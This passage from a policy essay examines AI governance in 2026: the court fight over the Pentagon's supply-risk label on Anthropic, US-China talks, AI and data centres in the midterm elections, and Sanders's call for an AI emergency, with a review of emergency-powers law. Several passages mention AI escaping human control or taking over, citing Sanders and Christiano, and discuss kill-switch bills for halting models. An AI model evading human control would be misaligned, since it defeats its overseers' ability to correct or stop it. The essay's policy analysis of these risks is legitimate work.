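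Their questions at the hearing in May help explain this. Katsas thought the current Claude's behavior didn't matter much because the AI of three months later would be "totally different", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

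The majority's caution is understandable. Judges can't predict how next year's model will behave, and wrongly trusting a supplier could get soldiers killed, which is worse than the mostly financial harm of wrongly rejecting one. The same three judges weighed the risks this way in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict" and described the harm to Anthropic as relatively contained.

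Every frontier model is a black box that its makers will soon replace. If those traits and an official's distrust of the company are enough to justify excluding it, officials can exclude any AI company they distrust. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

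The two rulings suggest that when officials invoke national security, judges can still check the paperwork, the legal definitions and whether the officials' stated reasons match their conduct. Judges are much less willing to check forecasts, and most security arguments about AI are forecasts. Lin's ruling also depended on how much Trump, Hegseth and Michael had said and written. A more careful administration could write a longer memo and post nothing on social media, which would leave a judge with far less evidence.

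Litigation made the decision more open. Anthropic saw the full documents behind the designation only after it had sued. Supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. By the time of the hearing, only one brief supported the government. However, a small supplier probably couldn't have paid for two lawsuits. The courts were also slow. The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude from its systems was due to end about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

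Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin found the other designation illegal.

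### The democratic case for racing

The best argument for putting the race first is that voters can regulate AI only where their governments have authority. If Chinese companies built the most capable models, Americans and Europeans could still decide which products to allow in their own markets. But the developers would answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and no American regulator could inspect their laboratories or order them to stop a dangerous training run. A democracy that fell far behind might lose most of its influence over the technology, even if its own rules were excellent.

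This seems right, and anyone who wants democratic control of AI should care who leads. But a government can protect a lead without exempting its companies from rules. For example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which does not weaken consumer protection at home. Sometimes the race is a reason for more regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the government could force AI companies to guard their models' weights against Chinese theft, which would also keep the models away from terrorists.

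The defenders argue that voters can control one national rule more easily than fifty state rules. Most Americans can't vote in California, but many leading AI companies have their headquarters there, so its legislature can in effect make rules for the whole country. With a single federal law, voters everywhere would know whom to blame if it failed. A single law would also help small companies, which struggle to follow dozens of different ones.

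That is a good argument for a federal law, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked the states' laws without putting a federal one in their place. For ten years, voters worried about AI would have had no legislature to turn to except a Congress that had done almost nothing. The December order is worse in this respect, because it lets unelected government lawyers choose which state laws to challenge. A three-year override combined with real federal rules would fit the argument much better, and Congress would have to defend its record before renewing the override.

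Hobson and Corry's worry about measures that never stop also applies to the race. A country that builds superintelligence first would still have to stay ahead, and one that falls behind would have even more reason to hurry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that treating AI as a national contest makes countries less cautious and international agreements harder to reach. At the extreme, a country that feared losing might attack its rival's data centres.

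### Talks with China

The strongest reply from people who want to race is that China wouldn't slow down even if America did. Events in autumn 2026 make this somewhat less convincing. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

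In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi later went further and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Anthropic had wanted a similar limit in February, when it refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that a supplier may not impose a limit that a president may accept, but it can't easily claim that the limit itself would endanger the country.

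The importance of the talks is easy to overstate. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement, and Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Leaders can also promise human control while their companies continue to race, because such a promise barely constrains them until someone can check it. Inspecting a rival's military AI would be very hard, since software is much easier to hide than missiles.

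Even so, both governments evidently think some dangers are worth discussing with each other, which undermines the idea that any restraint amounts to surrender. But the talks were no more open than the decisions that the race had been used to justify. Neither Congress nor the public has a text to read, so nobody outside the two governments can tell what they promised or whether they are doing it.

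## AI in the 2026 United States midterm elections

Voters had very little say in the decisions that officials justified by the race with China. They got a chance to respond on 3 November 2026, when Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands. Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The midterms were the first national election in which many candidates campaigned on AI, so they are the best evidence so far of how many voters accept the claim that AI outranks other priorities.

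### How AI reached the campaign

Most voters encountered AI through data centres. Few Americans had an opinion about them until 2025, but by 2026 companies were proposing them in hundreds of places. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* shows residents from Minnesota to Virginia complaining that the buildings are loud, lower the value of nearby houses and divert electricity and water. At a meeting in New Jersey, a resident told local officials to end a project, resign or face legal action. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), voters most feared higher electricity bills. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, had no motive to exaggerate the backlash.

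PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. All three states have attracted many data centres.

*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on "tech accountability". It puts the cost at about $60 million and says it found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It argues that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 must have had good evidence that this one worked. But campaigns also copy each other, and the count isn't limited to advertisements about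 AI. One example, from the Nevada governor's race, attacked the Republican for his links to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk.

AI also entered the campaign through jobs. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and the cost of living, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Calling AI the most important issue is close to purely a claim about its priority over other issues. El-Sayed also wanted a new cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence.

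Fear of catastrophe played a smaller part in the campaign, although on 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Ten days later AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, began a survey of 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares among Republicans and Democrats. Wanting human control isn't the same as fearing extinction, but the result suggests that Trump's dismissal was out of step with much of his party.

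### Opinion and salience in the polls

In autumn 2026, a campaigner could cite a poll showing that nearly everyone cared about AI, or one showing that hardly anyone did. The table compares eight results. The September AP-NORC survey comes from Labow, and the October NBC News poll from Reason. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers the Quinnipiac University, Gallup and October AP-NORC results. The exit poll figure comes from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that try to influence AI policy.

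| Poll | What people said | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | AI guardrails are important | 91% | Opinion |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | They support independent safety standards even if these slow development | 86% | Opinion |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | They oppose an AI data centre in their community | 72% | Opinion |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Opinion |
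| NBC exit poll, 3 November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | Salience |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Salience |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to their vote | 30% | Salience |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Salience |

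The first four results are about what people want, and they are lopsided. The 91% means little because people can call guardrails important without giving anything up. The 86% is more informative because the question mentions a trade-off, though slower development is an abstract sacrifice for someone who doesn't work in the industry. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and only 8% thought it was too slow.

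The other four results measure how important AI is to people, and they range from 3% to 56% within about five weeks. Most of that spread comes from the form of the questions. In AP-NORC's October survey, people could name as many issues as they liked. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69%, the Iran war 64% and AI 35%. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these five issues. The 35% therefore includes everyone who named AI at all, and for many of them it was probably one of the least important issues they named. When NBC News asked for the single most important issue, only 3% chose AI data centres. That figure probably understates concern about AI as a whole slightly, because someone worried mainly about losing a job to AI might not choose data centres.

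The exit poll asked voters how much of a factor the subject was, and the 56% combines the answers "crucial" and "major". The question didn't make voters choose between issues. Suppose a woman in Ohio votes mainly because of grocery prices and partly because her health insurance has become more expensive. She also dislikes the data centre a company wants to build two miles from her house. She can truthfully call data centres a major factor in her vote, which puts her in the 56%. She may or may not mention AI when AP-NORC asks for her most important issues, and she won't be in NBC's 3%.

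The polls also differed in smaller ways. The exit poll reached only voters, at the end of a campaign full of advertisements about data centres, while AP-NORC interviewed adults in general three weeks earlier. It is also unclear how much of the 56% is about AI more broadly. Gage describes the question as being about AI and data centres, but Reason describes it as being about AI data centres. A voter who answered "major factor" may have been thinking only about an electricity bill.

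CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) illustrates the difference between opinion and salience. Large majorities in every Senate battleground state opposed a data centre in their own community, including most self-described Republicans. Those Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue did not matter enough to change their vote.

Reason makes a fair objection to reading much into the 3%. If people dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, the 85% who named the economy probably include some people concerned about AI. But these voters put prices first, and cheaper electricity would satisfy them even if AI companies built twice as many data centres, so they should not be counted as believing that AI should come before other issues.

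### The votes on data centres

In some places voters could decide about data centres directly, through 41 local ballot measures that mostly proposed bans, temporary moratoriums or stricter zoning. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of the 41, in ten states, according to Gage's guide, updated on 6 November. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, gave the same result on 5 November. Reason had reported a day earlier that the opponents won all but two, but some results were probably still coming in. Merchant also quotes a report by the news site Semafor that more than 30 localities in nine states had voted for restrictions, which looks like an early and incomplete count.

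The measures varied. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data-centre companies that ask for tax breaks.

The result of 40 out of 41 comes only from places where enough residents were already angry to get a measure onto the ballot, so it doesn't show how the average American town would vote. Polls are better evidence of that, and they also found majority opposition. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and Quinnipiac's figure in September was 72%.

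These votes have more input legitimacy than anything else in American AI policy, because residents answered a specific question about something they understood and their answer became law. The three attempts to override state AI laws look very remote from voters by comparison. A city charter provision is also likely to outlast the anger that produced it, as Britain's carbon budgets outlasted the climate protests.

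The weakness of local votes is that each town decides only for itself. If a company builds in the next county instead, the people there get the noise and the higher demand for electricity without anyone having voted on it. The combined effect of local votes could also be much larger than any one town intended. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. If that is even half right, people worried about their electricity bills might do more to slow frontier AI than Congress ever has, without being asked whether they want to slow it. Many might well say yes, given that 64% think AI is developing too fast. The estimate is probably closer to an upper limit, though, because moratoriums end and companies can build elsewhere.

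### What the campaign money bought

Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, based on official filings as of 6 November. Groups that want less regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that want more spent $44.4 million.

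The main group on the first side is Leading the Future, which wants one federal AI law that overrides state laws. Among its biggest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million. Its main opponent, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic early in 2026. Much of the money on both sides therefore came from people and companies with a financial stake in AI.

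Hardly any of this spending helped voters learn about AI policy or why the groups were involved. Curi writes that the two groups spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, and that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. The groups want members of Congress who will vote their way on AI and remember who helped them, and the cheapest way to elect such members is to talk about whatever wins each district.

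Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, instead ran advertisements attacking candidates over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together targeted Republicans. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million campaign in four competitive House races as a test of how far anxiety about AI moves voters. Gage reports that all 11 candidates the two groups targeted lost.

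The defeat of all 11 Republicans whom Guardrails Alliance advertised against is weaker evidence of the advertisements' effect than it seems, because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans in competitive districts. If each had a 90% chance of losing without the advertisements, all 11 would have lost about 31% of the time. If the chance was 70%, all 11 would have lost only about 2% of the time. Both figures assume that the races were independent, which they aren't in a national landslide, so the true chance that all 11 would lose is higher. Guardrails Alliance also opposed some Democrats, and a Democrat's defeat in such a year would be much better evidence that the advertisements worked than a Republican's.

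Newsweek's evidence has a similar problem. It rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (a booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. Without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, this is very weak evidence that supporting AI contributed to the defeats. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, so many defeated Republicans would be likely to support data centres even if the issue had no effect on their races.

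There is stronger evidence that the industry's money achieved little. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that the super PACs in favour of faster AI struggled to turn spending into wins. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina, a Republican, received $4.5 million from them, more than anyone else, and lost to a Democrat who made an issue of data centres. Musk gave more than $400 million to candidates and causes of all kinds, far more than the AI super PACs spent, and his side lost the Senate races in Texas and Ohio. The same money might have worked better in a closer election. The industry's super PACs could afford to try again, because together they spent $27.9 million, little more than a third of the $75 million that Leading the Future raised from its three biggest donations.

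However, Reason mentions an analysis of advertising data which found that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their campaigns tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. According to Reason, this was because Republicans had turned against data centres as well, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Alternatively, candidates in difficult districts may have been more willing to experiment. Campaign staff from both parties also told the New York Post just before the election that the message was doing badly. So the 136 campaigns in Tech Oversight's count may have been wrong about what would work.

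### Was it "the AI election"?

Hashim wrote in Transformer the morning after the election that AI didn't seem to have decided how people voted, except in some local races and the ballot measures. Transformer had an incentive to conclude otherwise, because its readers and its main funder would like AI to matter to voters.

The other polls support Hashim. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). A month earlier, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) had found that the economy ranked first for both parties' voters. NBC's exit poll, the source of the 56% figure, found that voters were most concerned with economics and preferred the Democrats on that and almost everything else (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters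 find Democrats had edge*, 2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by the president.

In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The two-point gap is smaller than the survey's margin of error. Democrats won by a landslide five weeks later, but AI is unlikely to have been a large part of the reason.

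Reason calls the 2026 midterms a data centre election because a subject almost nobody was thinking about in 2024 became a major factor for more than half of voters. But it also says it would be silly to attribute such large margins to one issue. A fair summary is that AI decided the ballot measures, may have decided a few close races and did not decide who controls Congress.

### Do policymakers follow the public?

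Even if Democrats won for other reasons, they could still pay attention to what voters think about AI. Political scientists disagree about how often politicians do this. A 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues found that Congress did not follow the general public's lead in choosing issues.

AI was an exception in its early years, according to *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024). Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag for AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used lists of keywords to sort them into much the same three frames as in an earlier study of federal documents by Schiff: innovation, ethics and competition with China. A tweet could belong to more than one frame.

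Schiff then tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows the changes associated with a rise of one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing, in the public's tweets about AI.

| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Usual number per week | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | 6.66 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
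| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. A second model, which covered all three groups together and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, gave similar results. The public's attention to AI accounted for about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, while Congress's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's.

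Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general, but that the public's framing influences Congress only when it concerns the economy. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain for ethics, because the estimated effect is about two-thirds as large as for innovation, and members of Congress wrote so few tweets that a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Competition with China grew from almost none of members' AI tweets in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019, with no sign of public influence.

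The ethics frame grew in Congress too, from almost nothing to about half of its AI tweets, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. So legislators picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from academics and campaigners. But people who use the AI hashtag don't represent the whole country, and many of them probably work in technology. Tweeting about AI also takes far less effort than passing a law. Schiff warns that both groups may have been reacting to the same events, and that tweets from 2017 to 2019 can't show what happened afterwards.

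The 2026 campaign roughly fits this pattern. Politicians moved quickly when the public complained about costs, and if Reason is right, nearly every national politician except Trump stopped praising data centres within a year. Schiff's idea of innovation was mostly about growth rather than electricity bills, but both are economic matters. Meanwhile, decisions justified by competition with China, such as the December 2025 order against state AI laws, went ahead with no sign that voters had asked for them. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether competing with other countries should be a priority for AI policy.

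### A mandate, and what it covers

Four weeks after the election, Lori Trahan, a Democrat with a bill on frontier AI, argued that voters had backed guardrails and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

Democrats can claim a mandate on data centres, where voters in 41 places answered the question and almost always gave the same answer. The claim is weaker on frontier models, because almost nobody's vote depended on them. There, voters gave Democrats something closer to permission. If 86% of adults support independent safety standards even if they slow development, a legislator is unlikely to lose a seat by voting for them. But a legislator who quietly lets the bill die is also unlikely to lose a seat, since few voters will notice. The groups that do notice tend to get their way on such issues, and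 Leading the Future follows AI legislation closely.

The agreement between the parties makes a durable law more likely. Republicans and Democrats gave similar weight to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about the environment, even though PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans overall had grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the previous year. The 39% who trust neither party are a bigger problem. They would probably accept a law written by both parties more readily than one passed by Democrats alone, whatever the law contains.

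The case that the election distorted AI policy is that attention went to data centres rather than to AI models. A data centre has an address, neighbours and a planning application, so people can go to a meeting and object to it. "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes. Voters cannot hold a local referendum on whether a company tested its new model properly, and a moratorium on data centres in Ohio does not help a job applicant rejected by a recruitment program. If legislators conclude that voters want AI regulated by restricting construction, they could satisfy the public without regulating the models.

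It is too early to tell whether that will happen, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. There is no evidence yet that worry about data centres has pushed out other worries. Eight in ten people also wanted human control and protection for workers. Data centres may even have helped, by giving members of Congress who had never thought about AI a reason to hire somebody who had. But the same Associated Press polling in October found that voters in both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, so AI will have to compete for time with subjects that voters care about more.

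Social media is a discouraging precedent for AI regulation. In the autumn of 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released internal documents, including research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Her testimony to the Senate angered members of both parties, who introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a few months later. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders worried about censorship and did not bring it to a vote before that Congress ended. In 2025 Congress did pass a much narrower law, which requires platforms to take down intimate images published without the subject's consent. By that precedent, limits on data centres will come quickly and rules for models slowly, if at all.

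AI campaigners have far more money than online safety campaigners had, and they have another new advantage in that a majority of both chambers has just won an election in which being hard on technology companies was normal. But the president, who called the danger a hoax in September, can veto whatever Congress passes. Hashim's most optimistic count for the Democrats gives them 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, so overriding a veto would still take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

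## The call for a national emergency over AI

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech changed no law, and a senator has no power to declare a national emergency, although news sites reported that he had. Sanders was asking Congress to pass a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A president who declared the emergency in a signed proclamation would gain access to more than a hundred extra powers, though few of them would do what Sanders wants.

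### What Sanders asked for

In a speech quoted at length in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), Sanders said that AI "demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He listed threats to jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He also suggested that recent outages at banks, airlines and the National Security Agency might be the start of worse breakdowns, although the administration denied that they were a major coordinated cyberattack. His greatest fear was that AI would escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. He admitted that he was not an expert and that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but he "would rather be safe than sorry". The signatories of the 2023 warnings made much the same argument about the stakes, but without as specific a remedy.

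That remedy is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that the bill has been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. He is set to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill went to a different committee. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, sees the speech as preparation for the 2028 presidential race and human survival as the next political fight over AI.

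Sanders claimed a mandate from the local votes against data centres, which he called "an unmistakable message". By Giella's count, opponents won 46 of 47 measures. But those voters were deciding about buildings near their homes, so the results are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. A September poll reported in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) is better evidence. It found that about six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

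Sanders made a ranking claim and a trumping claim, but not the exception claim. A ban on superintelligence would put safety ahead of economic growth, science and competition with China. Yet he asked for it through a bill, which needs votes in both chambers and a president's signature. His earlier bill for a moratorium on data centres had a similar logic, which was to stop the technology so that ordinary procedure has time to work. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the aim as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

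The word "emergency" therefore had about as little legal effect as it did when British councils declared climate emergencies, although the councils had voted on theirs. If Sanders were taken literally, the extra powers would go to President Trump, who in September called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

### How an American emergency starts and ends

The US Constitution gives the president no general emergency power, so presidents depend on powers Congress has granted by statute. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how they activate most of these powers. The president signs a proclamation that an emergency exists, names the statutes he or she intends to use, publishes the proclamation and sends it to Congress. The Act doesn't define an emergency, and Congress doesn't have to agree that one exists.

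Gene Healy of the libertarian Cato Institute told Congress that declaring a national emergency gives the president access to over 130 statutory powers, a figure from the Brennan Center. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, he complained that most of them require little more than the president's signature.

An emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by issuing a short notice. The president can also end it at any time. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't overrule the executive in this way, and Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply.

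Two episodes show how much ending an emergency depends on the president. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to get money for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low and that Trump said "I didn't need to do this". Congress voted twice to end that emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* recounts that President Biden opposed Congress's 2023 resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency but signed it.

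Courts sometimes block the use of emergency powers, as when the Supreme Court rejected Biden's use of the Covid-19 emergency to cancel student debt. Some Democrats had also urged him to declare a climate emergency because Congress would not act, according to *Partisan Emergencies* (2025), a Virginia Law Review article. Politicians in both parties have thus treated a declaration as a way around Congress when it refuses. The legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

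### Which powers could reach an AI company

Most emergency statutes deal with wars, disasters or foreign enemies, and Congress wrote them without AI models in mind. The table compares two that require an emergency declaration with two laws that a president can use without one.

| Law | Needs a declared emergency? | What a president could do to an AI developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | Yes | Block dealings with foreign customers, investors or suppliers | The threat must come largely from abroad, and information is partly exempt |
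| Communications Act, 1934, section 706 | Yes | Shut radio stations or, in a war or under threat of one, wired networks | Covers communications, so computing inside a data centre is a stretch |
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | No | Demand information or put government orders first | No clear power to stop a model |
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | No | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Americans' own use is outside its direct reach |

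None of these clearly lets a president order a company to stop training a model for its own use in the United States, as a pause would require. A president could try to stretch one of them, and IEEPA is the most tempting because its wording is broad. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, so a court might also doubt that it authorises a ban on training.

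The strongest federal action against an AI model so far, the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, did not require a national emergency. Members of both parties asked what legal authority the department had and how the company could get access restored. In *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency*, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, they worried that such an action could substantially restrict the use of advanced models in general. Their worry was reasonable because developers serve customers in many countries and employ foreign engineers.

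So far, emergency law has done more to speed up AI than to slow it down. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because of the electricity that new technology would need.

### Frazier's warning

In October, about seven weeks before Sanders spoke, Kevin Frazier (2026) argued on the Cato Institute's blog that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers routine. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, he worries that state and federal officials will get used to invoking them before any emergency has occurred.

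The case against declaring an emergency is strongest when the danger is a forecast. When a governor declares an emergency after a hurricane, everyone can see the damage and when it has been repaired, but nobody can see a 5% chance of losing control of AI. If a forecast is enough to justify emergency powers, officials can invoke them at any time and, as Hobson and Corry warned about risks in general, never have to give them up. A lecture on the presidency published by LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that actual crises, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, will also enlarge the president's emergency powers.

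Recent history gives Frazier some support. Goitein describes five earlier declarations outside IEEPA, all made in response to sudden and unexpected events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. The border wall declaration broke with that restraint. During Covid-19, Hungary's government became so used to ruling by decree that it applied its powers to sightseeing buses.

The AI proposals that most resemble emergency powers are "kill switches". In July Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In November an expert panel gave Governor Gavin Newsom of California recommendations that include a state power to halt dangerous models (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to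 halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

Their objection is good, but it applies more to badly drafted powers than to the idea of a shutdown. Sanders compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which every state would close. A health inspector who closes a restaurant uses an ordinary power rather than an emergency one, with written standards and a right of appeal. A law that let inspectors close any restaurant that might one day serve bad food, for as long as they liked, would be much closer to what Frazier fears.

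In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend a wider use of emergency powers, but they call their framework restrictive, and its tests include broad agreement between the parties. A declaration to pause AI would fail that test today. It would also fit badly with Goitein's older examples, because scientists have publicly warned about AI for years, and a legislature has time to deal with an expected danger.

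### The case that legislatures are too slow

Congress has had time to act on AI but hasn't used it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that "the AI emergency is upon us" and that the usual way of regulating cannot keep up. Congress normally passes a vague law and leaves an expert agency to fill in the details. This is slow and gives the industry many chances to weaken the rules. The Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and has allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies. Kornbluh also quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

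If Christiano is right, a bill that passes next summer and takes a year to start would take effect too late, however well Congress had written it. Even if he is wrong, delay matters more than it used to. Kornbluh cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If so, an eighteen-month delay would allow about as much progress as three years did at the old rate.

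Slowness alone doesn't justify emergency rule, though. An official can act in an afternoon, but only if they know what to order, and the companies have most of that knowledge. Congress has also moved fast when it wanted to, as it did with pandemic relief. The eleven bills were already written and out of committee, so by September the obstacle was getting a vote.

Kornbluh proposes building speed into ordinary law through specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency fixed dates for setting treatment standards and barred companies from burying any waste that still had no standard after the final date. The ban meant that companies that might have welcomed a late rule needed it on time.

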